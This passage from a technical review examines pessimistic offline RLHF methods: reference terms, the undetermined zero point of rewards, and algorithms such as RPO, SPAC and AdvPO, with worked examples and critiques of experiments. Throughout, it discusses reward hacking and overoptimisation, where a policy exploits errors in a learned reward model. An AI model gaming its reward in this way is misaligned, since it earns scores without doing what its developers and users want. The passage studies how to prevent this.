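Subtracting a reference doesn't help here, because the recorded treatments are worth 1 under both hypotheses, so the subtracted value is constant. Both objectives lead to a treatment with a guaranteed value of 1, such as one dose of each drug. The data cover every individual step well, because each drug appears at each stage, but they don't cover the full courses. Zhan and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons of trajectories requires coverage of full trajectories. This condition is much stronger than coverage of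 individual steps, because the ratios for independent steps multiply.

Annotators could instead compare single actions in a given state, judging each by how well things would go if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Zhan and colleagues' third algorithm fits a model to these judgements and takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. It uses no minimum, so the constants are harmless and it needs no reference. But its guarantee requires the comparisons to cover all the available actions, and it needs a condition on how often the best action is only slightly better than another.

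### The missing zero point in other methods

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had already addressed this problem in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), in a simpler setting where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They subtract a reference vector from the policy's average features before finding the worst-case weights. Suppose that two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. The worst-case weight can then be as negative as the bounds allow, which lowers the value of every policy. Subtracting (1, 0) removes the first feature from the calculation. If the reference vector is the average features of μ_ref, the subtraction is the same as FREEHAND's. Zhan and colleagues show that their theorem recovers the guarantee for the linear case,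 up to logarithmic factors.

The zero point of a reward function can also be undetermined when there are no human comparisons. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. If the designer tested a robot only on grass and dirt, that reward function may not score lava sensibly. The method samples several reward functions that would explain the designer's choice, and the robot plans for the worst of them.

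This evidence only compares behaviors, so each sampled reward function can again have its own constant added to all its values. Suppose crossing the lava is worth −10 if lava is harmful and 6 if it is harmless, while a detour is worth 5 either way. A risk-averse robot that compares worst cases takes the detour. But if 20 is added to every value in the sample where lava is harmful, crossing is worth 10 or 6 and the detour 25 or 5. The worst cases are now 6 for crossing and 5 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by measuring each sampled reward against a baseline, such as the features of the robot's initial state. If staying put was originally worth zero, it is worth 20 in the shifted sample, and subtracting that baseline returns crossing to −10, so the robot takes the detour.

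For language models, a common way to represent uncertainty about the reward is to train several reward models and give each response the lowest of their scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this minimum isn't meaningful if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant for each prompt. If one model's scores for a prompt are all 10 lower than the others', the minimum will usually be that model's score. They add a small penalty to each model's training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. The comparison fixes the difference between the two rewards, and the penalty pulls their sum towards zero, so rewards of 12 and 10 become 1 and −1.

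This remedy also introduces a reference. When the two rewards sum to zero, the zero point is the average reward of the responses that annotators compared, so each model's reward in effect measures improvement over the policy that produced them. This is only approximate, because one network scores responses to all the prompts and may not centre the rewards correctly for new ones.

Even perfect centring doesn't provide the improvement guarantee, because the minimum applies to each response separately. In the following example, the reference gives y₁ half the time and y₂ the other half.

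| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| y₂ | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| y₃ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under both models, the reference's average reward is 0 and y₃'s reward is −0.5. But y₃ has the highest minimum reward of any single response, so a policy trained on that minimum would always choose it. Relative pessimism averages over the policy's responses before taking the minimum across the models. The reference then scores 0 and y₃ scores −0.5, so the policy doesn't switch to y₃.

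### Do later offline methods keep the reference?

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that has unlabelled records and can ask people a limited number of questions. Its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment and asks people to compare simulated trajectories. It chooses pairs for which the plausible reward functions disagree most about the preference. Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't affect this choice, because the choice depends only on differences in reward between trajectories.

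They don't cancel in the next step. Pace and colleagues state an absolute pessimism objective, which maximizes the worst-case value over transitions and rewards and has no reference term. The reference term appears only in the appendix, where they subtract the average reward of a fixed distribution of trajectories. They say that the proof needs this subtraction and that it doesn't affect the optimal policy.

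That last claim is true for a single known reward function, but the shifted table shows that it is false inside a minimum over reward functions. So the proof supports an algorithm with the reference term inside the minimum, but the paper states a different algorithm.

The practical version replaces the minimum with a penalty. It trains five reward models, averages their rewards, and subtracts a multiple of the largest disagreement between any two. Adding a constant to one reward model can change this method's choice too. With M1 and M2 as the reward models and a multiple of 1, the original values give the reference a score of 3 − 4 = −1, b a score of 2.5 − 0 = 2.5, and c a score of 4 − 4 = 0, so the method picks b. Adding 10 to M2 changes the scores to 2, −2.5 and 3, so the method picks c. With a multiple of 0.1, it picks c in both cases. Pace and colleagues used 0.1 in two small test problems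 and 1 in a simulation of sepsis treatment.

A simple fix would be to subtract each reward model's average for the reference trajectories from its scores. The models would then disagree by 0 about the reference, 0 about c and 4 about b, whatever the constants. It is unclear how much the omission hurts in practice. Reward models with similar architectures and training may end up with similar constants, in which case the fix would change little. The experiments mainly compare ways of choosing questions. On the sepsis task, for instance, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best possible score, on a scale of 100, while choosing the most uncertain pairs from the existing records took about 642. This result supports Sim-OPRL's way of choosing questions but doesn't test the effect of the missing term.

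*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also asks questions that depend only on differences. The algorithm trains several value functions and selects the two trajectories for which the gap between two of these functions changes most from one trajectory to the other, so a constant added to either function cancels. It uses a different kind of caution to train the final policy. It averages the reward models and uses a smaller discount factor where the value estimates vary most. Since this step takes no minimum over rewards, leaving out the reference term seems justified.

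The zero point still matters because lowering the discount factor is pessimistic only when values are positive. If an action leads to a state worth 50, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.7 reduces that state's contribution from 49.5 to 35. If a shift in the rewards makes the same state worth −50, the contribution rises from −49.5 to −35, and the uncertain action looks better than before. Yang and colleagues rule this out by assuming rewards lie between 0 and 1, but that range is a convention that the comparisons don't determine.

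On at least some tasks, OPRIDE's benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether it handles rewards correctly. With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE scored 59.1 on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, and the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 when every reward was zero. On a sweeping task, the scores were 78.5 and 29.0, so the comparisons clearly helped there.

The theory in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) follows FREEHAND and keeps the reference inside the minimum, subtracting the reference's average reward before picking the least favourable reward function. The algorithm they tested, DTR, instead normalises each reward model's output separately and averages the results, without taking a worst case. Normalising modestly raised the average score over nine simulated robot tasks, from 80.3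 to 82.9. Tu and colleagues also found that it lowered performance considerably when the true rewards were available, so normalising does more than change the units of the reward.

These robot tasks have another problem that a reference term does not solve. Annotators usually compare short segments of equal length, such as the 50 steps that Yang and colleagues use. Adding 1 to the reward at every step then adds 50 to both segments and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But in tasks such as hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls. Ignoring discounting, a policy that stays upright for 1,000 steps gains 1,000 from the shift, while one that falls after 100 steps gains 100. If the second policy is the reference, subtracting its value still leaves the first policy with a gain of 900 from the shift.

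The constant therefore determines how much staying upright is worth, and the comparisons contain no information about it. A large positive constant rewards survival above everything else, and a large negative one rewards falling over quickly. Comparing whole episodes of different lengths would provide that information. Language models avoid the problem when the reward model gives the whole response a single score, because the constant is then added once regardless of length.

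## What does the reference term become in language model training?

Standard RLHF uses a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves from an old one. A reference term instead subtracts another policy's reward, so any error that affects both policies equally cancels. A method can use either or both, and the two old policies can differ. Papers often write π_ref for both, so the formulas below use π₀ for the anchor, which the KL penalty keeps the policy near, and π_b for the baseline, whose reward the objective subtracts.

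### Limiting distance and cancelling errors

Suppose a chatbot writes 300-word answers. The comparisons show that greater accuracy is worth 1 point, but they leave the value of length uncertain. Each 100 words could be worth from −1 to 2 points, with a best estimate of 0.5. Three new policies each have a KL divergence of 5 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) from the current model. With β = 0.1, the penalty for each is 0.5. The current model is both anchor and baseline, and an empty answer with the current accuracy scores zero.

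| Policy | Estimated gain, less penalty | Worst-case value, less penalty | Worst-case gain, less penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| More accurate, same length | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 600 words, same accuracy | 1 | −6.5 | −3.5 |
| 100 words, 0.5 points less accurate | −2 | −2 | −5 |

With only a KL penalty, the developer gets longer answers, because every new policy has the same penalty of 0.5. With absolute pessimism, the developer gets short answers, because even the current length might be harmful. With relative pessimism, the developer gets the more accurate answers, because the uncertainty about 300 words cancels.

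*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that KL penalties, reward clipping and early stopping cap the available gain whether the reward is earned or hacked. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty was unnecessary after pessimistic fine-tuning of the reward model, and that the penalty excluded some good policies.

The reward model can also greatly overestimate a policy's reward when the policy is only a modest KL distance from the anchor. Suppose the anchor gives one response with a probability of one in a million, and the reward model overrates only that response, by 10 points. The root-mean-square error on the anchor's responses is only 0.01. A policy that gives the bad response half the time is about 6 nats from the anchor and incurs a penalty of about 0.6 at β = 0.1, but the reward model overestimates its average reward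 by 5 points.

The χ² divergence, which depends on squared probability ratios, does limit this kind of error. The policy's average error minus the anchor's is at most the typical error times the square root of the χ² divergence. Here the divergence is about 250,000, so the limit is 0.01 × 500 = 5, which matches the actual error. Because the limit applies to a difference between two policies, a suitable χ² penalty can be a cautious substitute for a reference term.

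A KL penalty can also accompany absolute pessimism. Hahami and colleagues replace each response's uncertain reward with a single effective reward,

r̃ = −τ · log E[ exp(−r/τ) ],

where the average runs over the plausible rewards for that response. A large τ gives roughly their mean, and a τ near zero gives roughly the lowest. Hahami and colleagues set τ equal to the KL coefficient for simplicity, but they note that the two have distinct roles.

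Their formula treats each response separately and subtracts no baseline. Keeping the policy near the reference doesn't replace subtracting the reference's reward. If M1 and M2 from the three-action example are equally likely and τ is 0.1, the effective rewards are 1.07 for the reference, 2.5 for b and 2.07 for c, so b comes first. Subtracting the reference's reward under each model before applying the formula changes the scores to 0, −2.43 and 1, so c comes first.

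### From a max–min problem to a training loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use both an anchor and a baseline. Their objective is

max over π of min over r of { E_π[r] − E_b[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ·L(r) }.

E_π and E_b are averages over the policy's and the baseline's responses to the same prompts, and L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Zhan and colleagues had sketched a similar penalty objective for FREEHAND. Liu and colleagues add the KL term, which lets them turn the game into an ordinary training loss.

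They first reverse the order of play, so that the adversary picks a reward function before the policy responds. Moving first never helps the adversary, and it makes no difference if the class of reward functions is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the objective is convex-like. Convex-like means that for any weighted average of two reward functions' scores, the class contains a single reward function that scores no higher than that average under every policy. Reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, with suitably bounded weights, meet both conditions.

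The exchange can fail. Suppose no annotator compared two responses, and there are only two hypotheses, that the first response is worth 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The baseline chooses each response with probability 0.5. If the policy moves first, it can't guarantee any gain over the baseline, but if the adversary moves first, the policy picks the response worth 1 and gains 0.5. The order stops mattering if mixtures of the two hypotheses are added, because the adversary can then value both responses at 0.5 and leave the policy no gain.

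Without the KL term, every policy is equally good against those values, so the reversed problem wouldn't identify the coin toss as the safe choice. The KL term gives each reward function a unique best policy. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the best policy against the adversary's first move also solves the original problem. The reward functions that a neural network can represent may not satisfy these conditions, so the exchange is an assumption for real language models.

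The best policy for a given r is the familiar one from RLHF,

π_r(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x),

where Z_r(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Its reward minus its KL penalty equals β·log Z_r(x), so the problem becomes

min over r of { β·E[log Z_r(x)] − E_b[r] + λ·L(r) }.

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[ π_r(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β·log Z_r(x).

Substituting this into −E_b[r] produces −β·E[log Z_r(x)], which cancels the first term of the problem. The normalising constant also cancels inside L, because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt. After dropping a constant and dividing by λ, the problem is

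minimise over π: L_DPO(π) + (β/λ) · E_b[ −log π(y|x) ],

where L_DPO is the average over the comparisons of

−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which raises the probability of the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The computation no longer includes an adversary, and lowering λ increases the weight on imitation, as it does in ATAC.

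### What the extra term changes

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The anchor gives them with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data contain only one comparison, in which a is preferred to b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's. A policy that never gives b minimises the loss however it divides its responses between a and c, so DPO might produce a policy that gives c half the time.

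With a as the baseline, RPO adds −log π(a), and the best policy always gives a. With the anchor as the baseline, c keeps its 10% probability and a gains probability only from b. The adversary can make any change in c's probability look harmful because no comparison involved c. It can lower c's reward if the policy gives c more often and raise it if the policy gives c less often.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses another form of this second version. It adds a multiple of KL(π₀ ‖ π) to the DPO loss. This KL term equals the SFT loss on the anchor's own responses, plus a constant. The usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀). If the anchor gives two responses probability 1/2 each and the policy's probability for one of them approaches zero, the usual penalty never exceeds 0.7 nats, while the reversed one grows without limit.

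Ahmed, Wang and Wang proposed another robust form of DPO in 2026. It optimises for the worst-case reward in an uncertainty set that depends on the data. They show that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model can produce this policy.

The DPO loss already includes π₀, but its pull towards the anchor weakens as the policy moves away. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) expands the loss around the anchor and finds a squared term that would act as a KL penalty if the responses came from the current policy, but in offline training they come from an older one. Once the policy has moved, this term can lower the probability of both responses in a recorded pair and raise the probability of responses outside the dataset.

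The proposed remedy weights each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is than the anchor to produce its two responses, and limits extreme weights. In a four-action example, the unweighted term's gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient when β was large, but could point partly against it when β was small. The weighted term's gradient stayed close to the KL gradient's direction in both cases.

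RPO counteracts the drift by raising the probability of particular responses, but it doesn't fix the squared term. Liu and colleagues explain that β controls only the size of DPO's gradient on each comparison, while the SFT term also changes its direction.

### Dropping the baseline

Without the −E_b[r] term, nothing cancels β·log Z_r(x), which depends on the reward's undetermined zero point. If the reward class allows shifting rewards by any constant, the problem then has no solution, as was the case with absolute pessimism.

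Each way of fixing the zero point gives a different training loss. If the anchor's average reward is zero for every prompt, the leftover term equals β·KL(π₀ ‖ π), and the result is RPO with the anchor as its baseline. If the worst response has a reward of zero, the leftover term is β times the largest value of log[π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)] over all responses. The loss would then penalize the model for making the worst responses rarer, even though a developer wants them to be rare.

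A developer could also choose the zero point so that Z_r(x) equals 1. This would leave only the DPO loss, with no pessimism. The choice of baseline therefore determines which responses the extra loss protects.

### The improvement guarantee

The short proof for relative pessimism becomes stronger with a KL penalty. Let the anchor also be the baseline, and begin with a hard-edged uncertainty set. The score of a policy is now its worst-case gain over the anchor minus β·KL(π ‖ π₀). The winning policy π̂ again scores at least zero, so if the true reward is in the set,

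J(π̂) − J(π₀) ≥ β · KL(π̂ ‖ π₀).

With β = 0.1, a policy that ends up 10 nats from the anchor must have gained at least 1 point of true reward. Ordinary RLHF satisfies the same inequality for the fitted reward, but that doesn't guarantee a gain in true reward if the fit is wrong. When max and min can be exchanged, the lower bound can be increased by β·KL(π₀ ‖ π̂).

In the penalty form, the true reward r* may fit the recorded choices slightly worse than a false one, because the choices are noisy. The same steps then give

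J(π̂) − J(π₀) ≥ β · KL(π̂ ‖ π₀) − λ · [ L(r*) − min L(r) ].

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bracket is at most (3/N)·log(𝓝/δ), where N is the number of comparisons and 𝓝 counts the noticeably different reward functions in the class. If N is 60,000 and the logarithm is 30, the deduction is at most 0.3 at λ = 200, the setting in their experiments. A policy 10 nats away at β = 0.1 would still have a guaranteed gain of 0.7.

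As in ATAC's bound, λ must grow more slowly than N for the deduction to vanish. But RPO's bound has no sampling error for the comparison itself, because Liu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the distribution of prompts. It also adds a credit for the distance the policy has moved, which can be larger than the deduction.

Liu and colleagues' own theorem bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any policy that the data cover. The bound shrinks like N^(−1/2) and grows with the square of FREEHAND's coverage coefficient. It requires λ to be proportional to √N and to (1 + e^R)², where rewards range from 0 to R. With the numbers above, the recommended λ is about 126 for R = 1, close to the 200 used in the experiments, but about 200,000 for R = 5. At the larger λ, the deduction in the improvement bound is about 300 points, although rewards range only from 0 to 5.

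The theorem also sets β to 1/√N, which is about 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons. This reduces the credit for moving 10 nats from 1 point to 0.04. As with ATAC, the settings suited to competing with the best covered policy differ from those that best protect existing behaviour.

Neither bound gives a useful prediction for a large network. By the same crude count as before, the bound on the bracket is nearly four million for seven billion 16-bit weights and 60,000 comparisons, before multiplying by λ. The derivation indicates whether each setting should make the policy more or less safe, but evidence that the policy is better has to come from experiments.

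### Chosen responses as the baseline

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and the starting model as the anchor. This baseline is convenient because DPO already computes the probabilities of those responses, so the SFT term adds almost no computation. The preferred responses should also be better than average, which makes them a stronger baseline.

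However, the baseline now pays a KL penalty of its own. The guarantee becomes

J(π̂) − J(π_b) ≥ β · KL(π̂ ‖ π₀) − β · KL(π_b ‖ π₀) − λ · [ L(r*) − min L(r) ].

The new term can be large when another model wrote the responses. Suppose the responses average 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and the KL divergence from the baseline to the anchor averages 0.5 nats per token. The total is 150 nats, so at β = 0.1 the learned policy could fall up to 15 points short of the baseline. Fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred responses before using it as the anchor would reduce this term.

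This choice of baseline also gives up the automatic guarantee that the trained model will do at least as well as the starting model. In the example with a, b and c, suppose c is really worth 5. The anchor's average reward is then 1.175. RPO with a as the baseline still always gives a, for a reward of 1, so training makes the model worse. With the anchor as the baseline, c keeps its 10% probability and the policy's average reward is above 1.175.

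The same choice did better when c was worth nothing. Preferred responses are a sensible baseline if a developer trusts them more than the starting model's other behavior. The anchor is safer if the starting model already works well in ways the comparisons don't test.

### SPAC

RPO removes the adversary before training begins. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, instead adapt ATAC's repeated game between actor and critic. In their algorithm, SPAC, the actor is the language model and the critic is a reward function f. Each round, the critic minimises

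avg[ f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ] + λ·L(f),

where y is a fresh response from the current policy π_t and y′ is a reference response to the same prompt. This is ATAC's objective with the loss on human comparisons in place of the Bellman error. The actor then makes PSPI's update, multiplying each response's probability by exp(η·f(x, y)) and rescaling.

Rescaling over every possible response is impossible for a language model, and a separate critic takes up memory. Ji and colleagues avoid both problems with the substitution used in DPO. If π is the policy after the update, then

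f(x, y) = (1/η) · log[ π(y|x)/π_t(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels, again because the critic's objective contains only differences between responses to the same prompt. Substituting for f turns the critic's objective into a loss for the next policy:

(1/η) · avg[ log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)) ] + λ·L_DPO(π),

with π_t as the anchor inside L_DPO and 1/η in place of β. Minimising this loss lowers the probability of what the model has just written, raises that of the reference responses, and fits the comparisons. The procedure counts as self-play because the model trains against its own latest output.

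The baseline stays fixed while the anchor moves every round. Multiplying the updates from T rounds together gives the same policy as a single KL-penalised step from the starting model, using the average of the critics and a KL coefficient of 1/(ηT). With η = 1, ten rounds correspond to a coefficient of 0.1. Ji and colleagues see a fixed KL penalty as an obstacle because it generally keeps the policy from reaching the true optimum.

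The extremes of λ resemble ATAC's. At λ = 0, SPAC becomes SPIN, a self-play method that imitates demonstrations. With a single round and an unlimited λ, it becomes DPO.

Ji and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most of order

(C·κ + R) · √( log(|Π|/δ)/N ) + R · √(K/T).

C is a coverage coefficient for the optimal policy, κ plays the same role as in FREEHAND's theorem, R bounds the absolute value of the reward, and K is the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the starting model. SPAC doesn't require the exchange of max and min that RPO relies on. C also isn't squared, but the recommended λ depends on C, and a developer wouldn't know its value.

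The experiments used only three rounds, so the theorem's last term is too large to guarantee much about them. If K is 10 nats, that term is about 1.8R, while rewards range only from −R to R. Reducing it to 0.1R would take about 1,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Like ATAC's theorem, this one also applies to a policy chosen at random from all rounds, not to the final model.

The theorem is about the optimal policy and doesn't state a guarantee of improvement, but its proof implies a weaker one. If the comparison policy is the one that supplies the reference responses, the coverage-dependent error term disappears, leaving statistical error and the actor's regret. This is much like ATAC's guarantee against μ.

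The practical loss differs from the one in the theorem. As the probability of a self-written response approaches zero, the first part of the loss falls without limit. The theory prevents this by bounding f and using a λ of order √N, which can make training numerically unstable. Ji and colleagues instead pass the first part through −log σ, which can't fall below zero, and use λ = 1. Their reference averages over the preferred and rejected responses, so it represents the whole dataset and is less selective than RPO's.

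### A baseline without an anchor

An algorithm can subtract a baseline's reward without using a KL anchor. POWER, another algorithm from 2024, keeps the subtraction but replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varying its responses. If every response has the same weight, the best policy for a reward function r is proportional to exp(r/β), which doesn't depend on the starting model. Subtracting the baseline's reward still cancels the policy's normalising constant, leaving a preference loss and an SFT loss.

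The improvement argument changes accordingly. If H is the entropy in the bonus and β its coefficient, then

J(π̂) − J(π_b) ≥ β · [ H(π_b) − H(π̂) ] − λ · [ L(r*) − min L(r) ].

Apart from the deduction for noise, a policy with lower entropy than the baseline must have earned more reward. A policy with higher entropy may have earned less. For example, with β = 0.1 and 10 extra nats of entropy, it could have earned 1 point less than the baseline. The KL version doesn't allow this loss when the anchor is the baseline, because its penalty is smallest there.

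### Preferences that no reward explains

Some sets of preferences don't fit any reward function. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No reward function can rank all three pairs this way. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) instead works with a general preference function, which gives the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt. Without a reward function, J(π) has no meaning, but a policy still has a win rate against any other policy.

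Relative pessimism carries over if the developer fixes a baseline and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against it over a set of preference functions. The baseline wins half the time against itself under every preference function, so the chosen policy wins at least half the time if the true function is in the set. This guarantee doesn't require a zero point. But repeating the process with each new policy as the baseline may produce a cycle. Starting from A, the learner would switch to C, then to B, and then back to A, with each new policy winning 70% of comparisons against the previous one.

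The usual goal is instead a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In this example, that policy gives each response a third of the time. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, apply pessimism both in this setting and to learned rewards. They propose two practical algorithms, P3O and PRPO, and objectives that are provably robust to overoptimisation.

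The choice of opponents matters when the preference function is uncertain. Suppose there is also a response D that no annotator saw, which could win anywhere from 10% to 90% of comparisons with the others. If the adversary may choose both the preference function and any opponent, the even mixture of A, B and C has a worst-case win rate of only 10%, because D might beat it 90% of the time. Always giving D also has a worst case of 10%. A policy that gives D half the time and the even mixture otherwise has a better worst case, 30%, because one half of the policy ties with any response the opponent gives. A pessimistic objective can therefore favour an untested response because an opponent might use it. If the opponents may use only A, B and C, the best policy is again the even mixture, which never gives D.

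## What do the language model experiments show?

An experiment that tests the reference term should train the same method with and without it, and keep everything else the same. Most language model experiments instead compare a pessimistic method with one that has no pessimism. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct test in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained their method, AdvPO, which uses relative pessimism, both with and without the reference.

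### AdvPO's uncertainty set

A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer. The language model turns a prompt x and response y into a list of numbers e(x, y), called an embedding. The last layer multiplies these numbers by weights φ and adds up the results, so the reward is r(x, y) = φᵀe(x, y). Zhang and colleagues treat the embedding as reliable because the language model was pretrained on a great deal of text. They model uncertainty only in the weights, which depend on a much smaller set of human comparisons.

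Their uncertainty set contains every φ for which

(φ − φ̂)ᵀ M (φ − φ̂) ≤ b²,

where φ̂ is the fitted weights and b is the radius. The matrix M is the sum of e·eᵀ over all the responses in the preference data, plus a small term that makes it invertible. The reward of a new response can then be wrong by at most b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e). If a feature has the value 1 in 10,000 recorded responses, the limit for a new response with only that feature is about b/100. If the feature appears in only four recorded responses, the limit is about b/2. This requires one reward model, whereas an ensemble requires several. The supporting proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so for a real model it's an open question whether the set contains the true reward.

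AdvPO chooses a single worst-case φ for the policy as a whole. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The worst case has an exact formula, and the policy's score is

φ̂ᵀg − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the estimated gain over the reference, and the second is the deduction for uncertainty. If the reward model's estimate of how much length is worth is uncertain, that uncertainty adds nothing to the deduction for a policy whose answers are as long as the reference's on average.

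Zhang and colleagues explain the reference term as a way to avoid too much pessimism, and they require the reference responses to have a positive true reward on average. The improvement guarantee doesn't need this condition, which has no clear meaning here because comparisons don't determine where zero is on the reward scale.

The matrix M has a related problem. A feature with the value 1 in every response cancels out of every comparison, so the comparisons can't determine its weight. But the feature is added into M thousands of times, which makes its weight appear almost known. Building M from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair would fix this. The error is harmless in AdvPO, where the feature also cancels out of g. Without the reference term, the error makes the uncertainty set too small, so the version without references isn't quite absolute pessimism over all the rewards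 that fit the data.

### With and without reference responses

In the first, synthetic experiment, a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training data for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The datasets were Anthropic HH, which contains conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random and set the KL coefficient to zero, to make overoptimisation as severe as possible. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward started to fall. With AdvPO, the policy stayed close to its starting model and the gold reward stayed high. So pessimism can restrain a policy without a KL penalty, but this experiment compared AdvPO only with PPO.

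The test of the reference term used human preferences and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses twice, with their order swapped. If its verdicts differed or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost against each opponent on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Pessimism | Reference responses | HH: AdvPO won / lost (%) | TL;DR: AdvPO won / lost (%) |
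|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | No | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO-ref | None | Yes | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO-noRef | On the average response | No | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |
| LWUN-s | On each response | No | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three models | On each response | No | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| Ensemble of five small adapters | On each response | No | 65.5 / 19 | 84 / 16 |

On TL;DR, AdvPO beat AdvPO-noRef, its absolute version, by 57 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. On HH, AdvPO won 73 comparisons and lost 61. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the reference responses, which were good on TL;DR and of mixed quality on HH.

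The TL;DR result is weaker evidence for relative pessimism than it first appears, because subtracting the reward of the reference responses seems to have helped a lot even without any pessimism. PPO-ref makes this subtraction but uses no uncertainty set. With a single reward model, the subtraction is a constant and can't change which policy is best, yet AdvPO beat PPO-ref by only 16 points, while it beat plain PPO by 57. The experiments didn't compare PPO with PPO-ref directly, and win rates against a common opponent don't always predict the result of a direct comparison.

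Subtracting the reward of another response to the same prompt likely helped by making training easier. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response, which adds noise to the updates, and the subtraction removes much of that noise. AdvPO would get the same benefit but AdvPO-noRef wouldn't, so the 57-point gap may be due as much to smoother training as to a better worst case.

Newer training methods already have this benefit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses RLOO, which samples several responses to each prompt and takes each one's reward minus the average reward of the others. If four responses have rewards of 3, 4, 5 and 8, the last gets 8 − 4 = 4, and it would still get 4 if all the rewards were 10 higher. Repeating the AdvPO ablation with RLOO would show how much of the gap remains when both versions have a baseline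 for each prompt.

The way Zhang and colleagues chose which saved model to test may also have favoured AdvPO over PPO. For PPO, they tested the saved model with the highest learned reward on validation prompts, which could easily be overoptimised. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had stopped rising, which works as a form of early stopping.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether AdvPO is robust to the choice of radius. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of b², from 1 to 15, so the largest radius was less than four times the smallest, and they report win rates only for the value they selected. They also didn't compare the trained policy directly with the reference responses, so the results don't show whether AdvPO ever did worse than its reference.

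### Penalising each response separately

Many methods apply pessimism to one response at a time. Hahami and colleagues describe three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining the scores of several reward models. The first takes the average score, the second takes the lowest, and the third takes the average minus a multiple of the variance. Coste and colleagues found that the second and third rules, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. This is evidence that pessimism works better than no pessimism, but neither rule has a reference term.

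Different pessimistic rules can give the same response very different scores. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. Taking the lowest score gives −2. Subtracting five times the variance (about 2.8) from the average (1.2) gives about −13, far below any model's score. Hahami and colleagues derive the multiple of five for a KL coefficient of 0.1 when the uncertainty follows a bell curve, and they point out that the rule is too pessimistic for lopsided cases like this one. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, they put its typical relative error at about 71%.

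According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the average when the ensemble is small or its members make similar mistakes. If every model in the ensemble scores long answers too high, the lowest score will be too high as well. A reference term wouldn't correct that error either, because the true reward would be outside the uncertainty set.

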